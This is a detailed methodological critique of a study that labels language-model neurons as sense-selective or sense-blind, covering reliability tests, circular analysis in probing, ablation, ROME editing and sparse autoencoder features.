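The most direct test of a label is to check whether the neuron gets the same label with other sentences. If there are no others, one can split the existing sentences in half and compute the signed *d* in each half.

With ten sentences per sense, each half has five. If a neuron has no sense difference, the chance that its *d* exceeds 2 in both halves, with the same preference, is about 0.009%, or about three neurons in the smallest GPT-2. Neurons that pass are therefore fairly trustworthy. But the test is strict, since a neuron with a true *d* of 2 would pass only about 28% of the time, and one with a true *d* of 3 about 82%.

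One can also correlate the two values of *d* across all neurons, which requires no cut-off. Because each half contains only half the data, the correlation understates the reliability of the full measurement. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which studies how irrelevant text changes models' answers, adjusts for this with the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

If the two halves have a correlation of 0.60, for example, the reliability of the whole set is 0.75. For word senses, all the sentences from one document should go into the same half, so that the other half is new text.

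Comparisons between words or models also need equal amounts of text. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) splits the data in half, identifies parts of a model from each half, and measures how much the two sets overlap. It uses the same number of examples for every model on a given task, repeats the split ten times, and compares the overlap with a chance level below 7%. The chance level would be much lower for sense-selective neurons, because two random sets of 286 neurons from GPT-2's 36,864 would share only about two.

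How much the results vary between repetitions depends on what changes. *NeST* (2026), a method for finding neurons related to safety, reports an average overlap of 76.8% when only the random seed for training its probe changes. This measures the instability of the training, not the effect of using different text. When the harmful prompts came from another dataset but the harmless prompts stayed the same, the overlap was above 90% for most models. Computing an SSI involves no training, so all its variation comes from the sentences.

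Bootstrapping, an alternative to splitting, draws new samples of the same size from the existing sentences, with repeats allowed. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses it to give each possible explanation of a neuron a probability instead of choosing one. A neuron that stayed selective in 85% of the samples could likewise have a score of 85%.

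*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) found ten cases in which disabling a group of neurons harmed the intended task before it harmed others. Nine of these findings held in at least 90% of 2,000 bootstrap samples, but the tenth held in only 39%.

Ait Hou and Hwa use 10,000 bootstrap samples for the confidence intervals of their overlap measure but give no intervals for the SSI. Bootstrapping the SSI would work poorly with so few sentences, because a bootstrap sample of five contains only 3.4 different sentences on average, and the repeats make the spread too small and the SSI too large. Split halves are safer for SemCor, but bootstrapping would suit CoarseWSD-20, which is larger.

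### What changes with a thousand examples

*DPN-LE*, the study of personality traits, used far more data than SemCor has for any word. It had 1,000 prompts for each end of a trait, such as high and low openness. With that many prompts, the standard error of a small *d* is about 0.045, so neurons almost never reach 0.5 by chance. The prompts drew on only 80 personality descriptions for each end, so they were not fully independent, but even 80 independent examples for each end would give a standard error of only about 0.16.

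The difficulty is that too many neurons pass. For openness, these are the shares in one layer of each model:

| Cut-off for the absolute value of *d* | LLaMA, layer 12 | Qwen, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 67.0% |
| 0.8 | 40.5% | 50.1% |
| 1.0 | 30.4% | 38.5% |

The prompts describe opposite personalities, so they differ in wording and tone as well as in the trait. It is not surprising that a third or more of the neurons in a layer respond to some part of that difference. More data makes the effect sizes accurate but doesn't make these neurons specific to personality.

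*DPN-LE* therefore adds a second criterion, keeping only the top 0.5% of neurons by the raw gap between each neuron's averages. This criterion determines nearly all of the selection, because the cut-off on *d* removes only 1% to 4% of the neurons that meet it.

As a result, changing the cut-off on *d* should hardly affect the final list, so passing a robustness test that varied only this cut-off would be weak evidence. The cut-off was 0.8 for LLaMA and 0.3 for Qwen, on the grounds that Qwen's activation differences are generally weaker. That may be true of the raw differences, but in these two layers a larger share of neurons exceeds 0.8 in Qwen than in LLaMA for every trait.

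A second test varies the share of neurons kept, which does affect the results. Changing the top 0.5% of neurons in each layer made the LLaMA model's answers express the traits fairly strongly (8.59 out of 10 on average) and kept them fluent (9.33). With 0.1%, the trait score fell to 7.55. With 3%, it barely rose, to 8.68, while fluency fell to 7.78. Reporting both scores at several settings is much more informative than stating that the pattern holds.

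The same difficulty would probably arise for word senses with hundreds of sentences per sense. Sentences about Java the island and Java the programming language differ so much in topic that many neurons may have an accurately measured *d* above 0.5 at the word "java". Statistical tests would then exclude few neurons, so the cut-off would depend on how large a difference must be to matter in the model's computation.

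### What a robustness report should contain

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* is a good example to follow. It uses 100,000 tokens of text per language, varies the cut-off over a range and compares methods using the same number of neurons at each setting. It also tests several alternatives to its measure of how far two distributions overlap. Three measures that don't depend on the scale of the activations select almost the same neurons, while two that depend on it select different ones.

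For sense-selective and sense-blind neurons, a report should include:

- the number of sentences for each sense of each word, and the number of documents they come from
- the share of neurons above 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and the share of active neurons below 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, next to the same shares for shuffled labels and for an untrained network
- these shares recomputed with 5, 10 and 15 sentences per sense for the same words, and with hundreds where CoarseWSD-20 provides them
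- the agreement between two halves of the sentences, with the sign of *d* kept and no document in both halves
- confidence intervals for the neurons discussed individually, and equivalence tests before calling any of them blind
- the probe's accuracy at every cut-off, on sentences that played no part in choosing the neurons

Most of this can be done with the activations already recorded. For the smallest GPT-2 and all 407 words, these are about 310 million numbers, or 1.2 gigabytes, small enough to shuffle a thousand times on an ordinary computer. Recording activations from the untrained network takes one more run over the same 8,400 sentences.

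## Testing whether the labels are right

A high SSI shows that a neuron separates two particular groups of sentences, but not that it would separate new ones or that the model uses the difference. To test their labels, Ait Hou and Hwa looked for neurons that detect word forms, trained probes to predict the sense, and disabled neurons to see what the model got wrong. They regard these tests as independent lines of evidence that their argument isn't circular. They also tried the labels on the practical tasks of predicting senses and editing a model.

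### Form detectors

A form detector is a neuron that fires reliably for one word and not for others. To find form detectors without using the sense labels, Ait Hou and Hwa gave each neuron two scores for each word:

consistency = 1 − (standard deviation / average), over all the word's sentences

specificity = Cohen's *d* between the word's sentences and sentences with other words

Ait Hou and Hwa multiplied the two scores and took the highest-ranking neurons as form detectors. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these neurons are sense-blind and 0.1% are sense-selective. They conclude that the neurons polysemanticity metrics flag mostly detect word forms.

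With ten sentences per sense, about 72% of neurons would fall below 0.5 by chance alone, so the 67.3% does not show that form detectors are blind more often than other neurons. Testing that would require the share for all neurons. For the form detectors as a group, a figure only slightly below 72% fits a typical true *d* of about 0.2, so most of them probably respond much alike to the two senses.

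The 0.1% can be compared with the average of 0.78% of all GPT-2's neurons that are selective. But the consistency score makes a low figure almost inevitable, because it uses the spread over all the word's sentences, and any difference between the senses adds to that spread. With equal numbers of sentences for each sense, a *d* of 2 doubles the total variance, and a neuron that fires for only one of the two senses has a standard deviation at least as large as its average, so its consistency is zero or negative. Ait Hou and Hwa didn't use the sense labels to find form detectors, but their score still penalises neurons that distinguish senses.

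Specificity includes a comparison with other words, which the SSI lacks. However, a neuron that responds to both lending and riversides would fire at every "bank" but not at "crane", "match" or nearly any other word in the set. It would count as a form detector, although it is the kind of compressed neuron that Ait Hou and Hwa want to tell apart from form detectors. Synonyms could separate the two kinds, and their overlap measure uses synonyms, but their definition of a form detector doesn't.

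### Probes for sense and word form

Ait Hou and Hwa trained logistic regression probes on the activations of each group of neurons. They used leave-one-out testing, training a probe on all the sentences but one, testing it on the remaining sentence, and repeating this for every sentence.

| Neurons | Accuracy for sense | Accuracy for word form |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91.1% | about 85% |
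| Random | 68.9% | about 85% |
| Sense-blind | 41.9% | about 85% |

They conclude that blind neurons encode word form but not sense, while selective neurons encode both.

On word form, a random group of neurons does as well as the neurons Ait Hou and Hwa call blind. As they say, this shows that word identity is spread across the model. It doesn't suggest that the blind neurons specialise in recognising words.

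The random group's score for sense is more informative. Fewer than 1% of neurons are selective, so a random group should contain very few of them, yet it predicts the sense with accuracy well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The sense labels weren't used to choose these neurons, so selection can't have inflated the score. Many neurons with a moderate SSI apparently carry some information about the sense, or about something correlated with it, such as topic or inflection. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a very sparse subpopulation encodes sense.

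### Choosing neurons on the test sentences

The 91.1% for selective neurons is less trustworthy because Ait Hou and Hwa don't say whether they recomputed the SSI each time they left a sentence out. If they computed it once from all the sentences, they had already used every test sentence to help choose the neurons.

This mistake is called circular analysis, or double dipping, and it can produce impressive results when there is no real effect. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), using brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task the viewers judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scans to select voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently to any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on half the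 scans and tested it on the other half.

The classifier identified both the type of object and the viewer's task more than 90% of the time, and it did just as well when Kriegeskorte and colleagues replaced the scans with random numbers. When they chose the voxels without using the test scans, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object. They had never trained the classifier on the test scans, so the whole error came from using those scans to choose the voxels.

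The same can happen with neurons. A neuron that doesn't distinguish the senses but reaches an SSI of 2 by chance would classify about 84% of those sentences correctly. Two such neurons that vary independently would together classify about 92% correctly, so neurons with no real preference could match the 91.1%.

The selective neurons are unlikely to be all noise, because more of them pass than would by chance. But if Ait Hou and Hwa chose them using the test sentences, the probe's accuracy mostly reflects what the SSI had already measured. Its accuracy on new sentences would be lower, by an unknown amount.

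### Why blind neurons can score below chance

Circular selection can also push the blind neurons' accuracy *below* 50%. Suppose a neuron has the same average activation for both senses of "bank", and we leave out a lending sentence with an above-average activation. The remaining lending sentences then have a slightly lower average than the riverside sentences, so a probe that compares the averages predicts the riverside sense for high activations and misclassifies the left-out sentence. If the left-out activation is below average, the averages shift the other way and the probe is wrong again, so its accuracy over all the sentences is 0%.

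Few neurons have exactly equal averages, but a weaker form of the effect remains. If no neuron distinguished the senses, probes on single neurons would average about 50% accuracy. Probes on neurons that had an SSI above 0.5 by chance would score higher, so probes on neurons below 0.5 would score lower, averaging roughly 45% with ten sentences per sense.

Leaving out a sentence also makes the two groups unequal. If there are ten sentences for each sense, removing a lending sentence leaves nine for lending and ten for riversides. A probe that has learned nothing will then predict the sense with more sentences, which is always wrong for the sentence left out. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) measured this effect on random data. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights had an average AUC of 0.23, where guessing gives 0.5.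 Two other kinds of classifier averaged 0.48, because their predictions were less close to the average label.

AUC and accuracy are different measures, so the 0.23 doesn't translate directly into a figure for Ait Hou and Hwa's probes. But they also used logistic regression, with C = 0.01, which usually means a strong penalty, so it is plausible that the imbalance contributed to their result.

The paper describes the probes' 41.9% accuracy as "near chance". If the probes covered all 407 words, they made about 8,400 predictions, and random error would rarely move the accuracy by more than a point or two. Accuracy this far below chance points to a fault in the test, so the result can't show that blind neurons contain no information about sense.

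One can easily fix both faults by leaving out a sentence from *each* sense, which keeps the groups balanced, and recomputing every SSI from the remaining sentences before training the probe. Austin and colleagues found that when labels were equally common, leaving out balanced pairs brought the average AUC on random data back to 0.50. Neuroimaging researchers have had similar trouble when removing the influence of nuisance variables. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* reports that repeating the removal inside every round of testing eliminated below-chance accuracy.

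### Disabling neurons

A probe can show only that information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Ait Hou and Hwa applied mean-ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset. They ablated the same number of neurons in each group, at the target word and in all layers at once.

In models of up to 345 million parameters, disabling selective neurons changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as disabling blind or random ones. In models with 12 and 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. These figures use KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the neurons are disabled. The divergence was tiny in every model, between 0.0001 and 0.001.

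Part of this contrast may come from mean-ablation itself, which barely changes a neuron whose activation is always close to its average. Neuron 1 from the worked example averages 2.2 for one sense and 1.2 for the other, so setting it to 1.7 changes it by 0.5 in a typical sentence. Neuron 3, which doesn't distinguish the senses, would change by only 0.2. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so ablating Neuron 1 could have about six times the effect even if the model's output were equally sensitive to both neurons.

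This calculation assumes that the average comes from sentences with the same word, but "dataset mean" could also mean an average over all the words in the dataset. If Ait Hou and Hwa used that average, a form detector would move far from its usual value, and the comparison would be fairer.

They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Higher perplexity means worse predictions. In GPT-2, they disabled 142 neurons per group for 53 words and recorded the change in perplexity separately for sentences with each sense.

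| Measure | Sense-A neurons disabled | Sense-B neurons disabled | Blind neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on sense-A sentences | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change on sense-B sentences | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Specificity is the absolute difference between the two changes. Ait Hou and Hwa report that disabling selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as disabling blind ones. They don't show the calculation, but dividing 1.59, the average of 0.66 and 2.52, by 0.24 gives the same number.

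That average combines two very different ratios, 10.5 for sense B's neurons and only 2.8 for sense A's. If the letters were assigned arbitrarily for each word, the two ratios should be similar over 53 words. Sense B may usually be the rarer sense, or a few words may have very large effects, but one can't tell because the paper gives neither a measure of uncertainty nor the results for each word.

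The bigger problem for sense A is that disabling random neurons *lowered* perplexity on sense-A sentences by 0.64, while disabling the sense-A neurons raised it by only 0.55. If an arbitrary group can shift perplexity this much, a rise of 0.55 is weak evidence that the label is right. The sense-A neurons have a specificity of 0.66, about twice the random group's 0.32, which is low because disabling that group shifted perplexity in the same direction for both senses. The effect for sense B is much clearer, with a specificity of 2.52. Repeating the test with many random groups would show how often one of them reaches either specificity by chance.

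Ait Hou and Hwa also disabled neurons in a single layer, layer 6, for ten individual words. Disabling selective neurons was 5 to 72 times as specific as disabling blind ones. For "match", the ratio was 5.5, but the blind neurons' specificity was 0.010, so the selective neurons' specificity was only about 0.055. They write that disabling the blind neurons damages both senses of "match" equally, but specificity would also be near zero if disabling them damaged neither sense.

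In the most convincing of these experiments, Ait Hou and Hwa used held-out sentences and compared the model's probabilities for words that indicate the sense, such as "loan" and "account" for the lender sense of "bank" or "river" and "shore" for the riverside sense. GPT-2 gave higher probability to words for the right sense 73% of the time. Disabling selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while disabling blind neurons lowered it by less than 1.

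If guessing gives 50%, disabling the selective neurons removes about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which is a substantial effect for so few neurons. But the model still tells senses apart 65% of the time without them, so the result doesn't support the paper's statement that they are "causally necessary" for doing so. The neurons could also be responding to the topic of the sentence rather than the sense of the word. A neuron that responds to finance would make "loan" more likely after "bank" even if it had nothing to do with the word "bank". Disabling the same neurons at another noun in the sentence would help separate the two explanations.

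### Information the model contains and information it uses

Probing and ablation can disagree about which neurons matter. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compares three ways of ranking neurons for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. Two of the rankings come from probes. The third uses the difference between average activations, which is Cohen's *d* without the division by the standard deviation. The "neurons" in this paper are the 768 numbers in the vector that passes between layers, not units of the feed-forward block.

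Ranking neurons by the raw difference between averages usually gave the weakest results for training probes. But it did best when Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations of the top-ranked neurons in multilingual BERT and looked at the model's word predictions. In most cases, changing the intended property (for instance, turning "makes" into "made") took fewer neurons with this ranking than with the others. This is encouraging for methods that compare averages, including the SSI, although dividing by the standard deviation could change the ranking considerably.

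The way the neurons were changed mattered even more. In a test of Spanish gender, setting 50 neurons in layer 2 to zero changed only 1% of the predictions. Shifting the same neurons towards the average for the other gender made 49% of the predictions wrong, and 37% were the right word in the wrong gender. The comparison isn't quite even, because the shift for the top-ranked neuron was eight times the difference between the averages, which may be well beyond its normal range. Still, the result suggests that setting a neuron to zero can underestimate how much a model uses it.

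The same intervention would work for word senses. One could take a lending sentence, set the selective neurons' activations at "bank" to their averages for riverside sentences, and check whether the model now predicts "river" rather than "loan". If it does, the neurons carry information that later layers use to distinguish the two meanings, whereas disabling the neurons would show only that some information was lost.

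Neurons with a high *d* may even work against the property used to select them. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with its activations on GPT-4's imitations. Disabling one of the neurons with the highest *d* in layer 21 lowered the literary style score of the model's own writing by about 13%, but disabling 50 of them raised the score from 0.793 to 0.997.

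This evidence is weak because the preprint gives the largest *d* as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another, and the model wrote from only three prompts. The ranking also ignored the sign of *d*, so some of the disabled neurons may have responded more strongly to the imitations, and disabling those should help. At most, the experiment suggests that a neuron that responds when the model reads a kind of text doesn't necessarily help the model write it.

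### Predicting the sense of a word

As a practical test, Ait Hou and Hwa trained probes to predict the senses of the 20 nouns in CoarseWSD-20. They divided the sentences into five parts and, for each part, tested a probe trained on the other four. For this task, "selective" means the top 25% of neurons by selectivity, whatever their SSI.

| Neurons | GPT-2 | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25% by selectivity | 89.8% | 89.3% |
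| All | 88.3% | not given |
| Sense-blind | 83.6% | 84.6% |

The selective neurons beat the full set by 1.5 percentage points in GPT-2. Dropping uninformative neurons often helps a probe when text is limited, because the probe then has fewer irrelevant numbers to fit. A random 25% of neurons would be a useful comparison, but Ait Hou and Hwa don't report one. They also don't say whether they chose the neurons separately for each of the five tests. With hundreds of sentences per word, though, circular selection should inflate the result much less than in SemCor.

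The blind neurons score 83.6% here, close to the result for all neurons. This is more surprising, because neurons with this label predicted the sense only 41.9% of the time in SemCor. One explanation is that they contain a good deal of information about the sense, but it is spread across so many neurons that a probe needs more than twenty sentences to find it.

The senses are also unequally common. Always guessing the more frequent sense would be right for 96% of the "bank" sentences and nearly all of the "pitcher" sentences. Unless Ait Hou and Hwa balanced the senses, some of the 83.6% could come from such guesses. They don't report how often these guesses would be right. Until someone does, neither 83.6% nor 41.9% is a sound estimate of how much can be learned about the sense from blind neurons.

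### Editing one sense with ROME

Ait Hou and Hwa's other application is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 for changing a fact in a language model. It alters the output vectors of the neurons in one feed-forward block:

1. Run the model on a sentence about the fact and record the block's activations at the relevant word.
2. Work out what the block would have to output there for the model to give the new answer.
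3. Add the required correction to the neurons' output vectors, with a larger share for neurons that were more active. (The method also adjusts the shares for how often neurons are active together.)

The correction then applies whenever the same neurons are active, including in sentences where the word has another sense. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 at "bank" in both senses, and another has 3 for a lender and 0 for a riverside. Without the adjustment in step 3, an edit to the lending sense has a strength proportional to 3 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 18 in a lending sentence and 3 × 3 + 3 × 0 = 9 in a riverside sentence, so it applies at half strength to the wrong sense. If ROME changes only the second neuron, the edit has no effect in the riverside sentence.

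To test this idea, Ait Hou and Hwa changed the model's prediction for one sense and measured the damage to the other. Editing only selective neurons scored 0.540 for selectivity, compared with 0.519 for standard edits and 0.512 for editing only blind neurons. The gain from editing only selective neurons over standard edits was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002) and was largest at layer 7, at 0.046.

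The gain is in the direction the example predicts, and the low *p*-value suggests that it was fairly consistent. But the gain is small, and its practical value is unclear because the paper doesn't define the score or say how many edits it covers. If 0.5 means that an edit affects both senses equally, all three kinds of edit are only slightly selective. Editing blind neurons alone scored just 0.007 below standard editing, which is little support for the claim that blind neurons spread edits indiscriminately.

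Reporting how often each kind of edit succeeded would also help, since an edit restricted to fewer neurons may change the target less. Editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether the gain comes from the labels or from changing less of the model.

### What a high effect size may be tracking

A neuron can separate new sentences by sense, and even affect the model's predictions, while responding to something that accompanies the sense rather than the sense itself. For example, many of Ma and colleagues' features for step-by-step reasoning also responded to a few associated words inserted into other text. The range of 45% to 90% given earlier includes weak responses, with a *d* as low as 0.2. Strong responses, with a *d* of at least 0.8, made up 23% to 66%. These figures are somewhat high because they use each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting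 the words.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what each feature detected and write examples to test the proposal. Some examples contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature. Others paraphrased reasoning that had activated it strongly, and were meant to keep the meaning without activating the feature. The researchers judged that none of the features tracked reasoning itself. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal wording of textbook problems.

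Their standard is demanding, because a few successful counterexamples could be enough for a feature to fail. The features' effect sizes were also modest, averaging 0.7 to 1.0 for the top 100, so the failure rates may not apply to neurons with an SSI above 2. But the same problem arises with word senses, because those groups of texts also differ in more than the property of interest.

A neuron that appears to detect the financial sense of "bank" can be tested with the sentence "After signing the loan papers, she tied her canoe at the bank", which contains a financial word but uses "bank" to mean a riverside. If the neuron fires as it does when "bank" means a lender, it is probably responding to financial vocabulary. A second test uses "bank" in the financial sense with no typical financial words before it, as in "He asked the manager of the bank". A neuron that tracks the sense should respond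 to the second sentence but not the first.

### A protocol for testing the labels

CoarseWSD-20 has enough sentences for "crane" to divide them into three sets of 79 per sense. A sound test for such a word could run as follows:

1. Divide the sentences into three sets, with equal numbers for each sense and no document in more than one set.
2. Use the first set to choose equally large groups of neurons: those with the highest *d* for each sense, active neurons with a *d* close to zero, and many random groups whose average activation and spread match those of the chosen neurons.
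3. Recompute *d* on the second set. Keep a neuron as selective only if it prefers the same sense and remains above the cut-off, and call it blind only if it passes an equivalence test, which 79 sentences per sense make feasible.
4. Train the probes on the second set and test them on the third. Repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of neurons, with shuffled sense labels. Accuracy should then be about 50%, and anything else indicates a fault in the procedure.
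5. Record the same neurons at synonyms for each sense, to distinguish a form detector from a neuron that responds to both meanings. Record them at another noun in the original sentences too, to detect neurons that follow the topic.
6. On the third set, shift each group of neurons from its average for one sense to its average for the other, and measure the change in words that indicate the sense. Compare the result with the random groups after shifting them by the same amount.
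7. Write new sentences with misleading clues, as in the canoe example, and check whether the neurons follow the sense or the clue.

SemCor is the only source here for the 251 verbs, and it has too few sentences for three sets. For these verbs, one can hold out one sentence per sense, choose the neurons and train the probe on the rest, and then repeat with other held-out pairs. The resulting accuracy would be a fair estimate for the whole procedure, but it wouldn't validate individual neurons, because each round may choose different ones.

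## Using the labels on sparse autoencoder features and polysemanticity scores

Ait Hou and Hwa developed the neuron labels to support their argument that the written form of a word causes much of the overlap that others attribute to superposition. They measured this overlap across whole layers, used the result to correct a polysemanticity score, and looked for similar overlap in the features of sparse autoencoders.

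### Pairs that share a word, a meaning, both or neither

For each word, they compared four kinds of sentence pairs. Each letter below stands for the average similarity between the model's activations in the two sentences.

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | *B* (both): "bank" in two loan sentences | *W* (word only): "bank" in a loan sentence and in a canoe sentence |
| Different word | *M* (meaning only): "bank" in a loan sentence and "lender" | *N* (neither): "bank" and "crane" |

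*B*, *W* and *N* each come from about 40,700 pairs, or 100 per word. *M* comes from about 12,500 pairs, because 251 of the 407 words had a synonym with enough sentences in SemCor.

The main measure is cosine similarity. It multiplies each neuron's activation in one sentence by its activation in the other, adds up the products for a whole layer, and divides the total by the lengths of the two activation vectors. The *lexical contribution ratio* combines the four averages:

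*R* = (*W* − *M*) / (*B* − *N*)

If *R* is positive, sharing a word makes the activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2, *R* falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, with a small rise around layers 8 and 9. Averaged over layers, *W* was higher than *M* in all nine models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

Suppose that sharing a word always adds *L* to the similarity and sharing a meaning always adds *S*. Then *R* equals (*L* − *S*) / (*L* + *S*), which is easy to mistake for the word's share of the added similarity, *L* / (*L* + *S*). Under this assumption, the word's share equals (1 + *R*) / 2, which is about 87% in GPT-2's first layer and 65% in its last.

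Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the model doesn't merely inherit this overlap from its input. They computed the same ratio for GPT-2's token vectors, before any layer has processed them, and got 0.713. The ratio is only 0.022 higher in the first layer, and it is below 0.713 in every later layer. For BERT and ELECTRA, the ratio is below their own baselines in every layer. The overlap looks more like a signal that enters with the token and weakens as the model adds context.

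On the Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, GPT-2's ratio ran from 0.98 to 0.57. Ait Hou and Hwa say this closely matches the SemCor result. The values move in the same direction but are much higher, perhaps partly because nouns showed stronger word effects than verbs in SemCor.

### What the ratio adds to the neuron labels

The ratio also uses synonyms, so unlike an effect size, it can distinguish a neuron for the word "bank" from one that responds to both lending and riversides. The table below starts from "bank" in a loan sentence and shows what each of the four invented neurons from the first section contributes to the sum in the cosine similarity. None of the four activates on "crane".

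| What the neuron responds to | *B* | *W* | *M* | *N* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bank" | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The financial meaning | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| Both the word and its financial meaning | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two concepts, lending and riversides | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A layer containing only compressed neurons of the last kind would have a ratio of zero, so the positive ratios are good evidence that word form contributes to the overlap. The sense-blind label alone can't provide this evidence.

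But the ratio describes a whole layer and doesn't identify the neurons responsible. Neurons with large activations dominate the sum, so a few dozen strong word neurons could produce a high ratio in a layer of thousands. The ratio also doesn't measure how much superposition there is. A ratio of 0.29 could come from a mixture of word neurons and meaning neurons with no compressed neurons, or from a layer in which compressed neurons contribute 71% of the overlap and word neurons contribute the rest.

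The interaction, *B* − *W* − *M* + *N*, might be a better guide to compression. In the table it is −9 for the compressed neuron and zero for every other neuron. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the interaction is smaller than 0.04 in all models and use this only to justify treating word and meaning as separate contributions. If they calculated the interaction in this standard way, its small size also suggests that compressed neurons contribute little.

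There are two reasons for caution. First, a neuron that fires only at "bank" in the financial sense, and not at "lender", has an interaction of +9 and would cancel out a compressed one. Second, 0.04 is not always small. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the average difference between *W* and *M* is 0.041 and the ratio is 0.45, so the full range from *N* to *B* is only about 0.09.

One could connect the ratio to the labels by computing it from the sense-blind neurons alone. If these neurons mostly recognise words, their activations at "bank" and "lender" should be hardly more similar than their activations at "bank" and "crane". Ait Hou and Hwa don't report this calculation, though it needs only activations they already have.

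### Correcting a polysemanticity score

A polysemanticity score is meant to be high for neurons that respond to many unrelated concepts. To remove the part that comes from repeated words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtract a fixed amount from the score of every form detector, a neuron that fires reliably for one word and not for others:

adjusted score = raw score − *R* × (average raw score in the layer)

Other neurons keep their raw scores. In layer 6 of GPT-2, *R* is 0.42. If the average score in that layer were 0.50, every form detector's score would fall by 0.21, so a detector with a score of 0.60 would drop to 0.39.

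Even on sentences chosen for their ambiguous words, the correction reclassified only 6.5% of the neurons in layer 6 that the raw score had flagged as polysemantic, and 10.4% on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa call these percentages a conservative lower bound, because they treated only the top 50 neurons for each word as form detectors.

These percentages are hard to judge because the paper doesn't define the raw score or the cut-off for flagging a neuron. It also doesn't explain how it turns a neuron's status for individual words into a single yes or no. Choosing 50 form detectors for each of 407 words means making 20,350 selections from a layer of 3,072 neurons. If those selections were random, almost every neuron would be a form detector for at least one word.

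They also report that 93% to 94% of the reclassified neurons have an SSI below 0.5, which they take as confirmation. With ten sentences per sense, only about 72% of neurons should fall below 0.5 even if none distinguishes the senses, so the higher figure probably comes from a different calculation. They may have averaged each neuron's SSI over many words. Nearly all neurons with no preference would then fall below 0.5, because their average SSI is about 0.37.

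A related estimate has a similar problem. For flagged neurons, about 57% of the sentence pairs that activate them share a word form. Ait Hou and Hwa caution that this figure applies only to text with ambiguous words. But if they counted the pairs from their four conditions, about 60% of those share a word by design, so a neuron that fired on every sentence would also score about 60%.

Computing *R* for the correction also requires sentences already sorted by sense, which limits the correction to sense-labeled datasets like SemCor. Ait Hou and Hwa leave a version without labels as an open problem.

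Ait Hou and Hwa's closest attempt was to remove directions from the activations instead of adjusting scores. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activations at a synonym from those at the word and found the main directions in these differences. Removing the top 20 directions from GPT-2 reduced the gap between *W* and *M* from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it. However, 62 differences give at most 62 such directions, so removing 50 takes out most of what separates those words from their synonyms. They don't report a test on other words.

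The details of that result also conflict. According to the paper, *W* rises and *M* falls as more directions are removed, but this would widen the gap. The sizes of the changes fit the reported gaps only if *W* falls and *M* rises. Replacing the synonyms with each word's nearest neighbours among GPT-2's token vectors, which requires no labels, gave directions that overlapped with the original ones by 0.19 to 0.25, compared with 0.026 by chance.

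Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measure selectivity without labels in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compare a neuron's output vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and check whether the strong matches are concentrated on a few tokens. They take a high concentration as a sign that the neuron has one coherent function. This wouldn't remove the lexical confound, though, because tokens are written forms. A neuron that promotes "bank", "Bank" and "banks" would look highly selective whether or not it distinguished a lender from a riverside.

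### Sense-blind features

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts that neurons mix together, so their features might also separate word senses. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this on public autoencoders trained on the running total that passes between GPT-2's layers. They counted a feature as active for a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for either sense, and as sense-blind if it fired for both senses with Cohen's *d* below 0.5.

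| Layer | Active features per word, 32,000 | Sense-blind | Active features per word, 128,000 | Sense-blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 31.7% | 31.5 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 29.1% | 26.4 | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 24.1% | 20.0 | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 17.7% | 15.2 | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 28.9% | 15.2 | 25.9% |

The autoencoder with 128,000 features does no better overall than the one with 32,000, and at layer 8 its share is noticeably higher. In Pythia-410M, the shares range from 19% to 36%. (The percentages don't equal the average number of blind features divided by the average number of active ones. At layer 11 of the smaller autoencoder, 3.9 out of 18.4 would be 21%. They are probably averages of each word's own percentage.)

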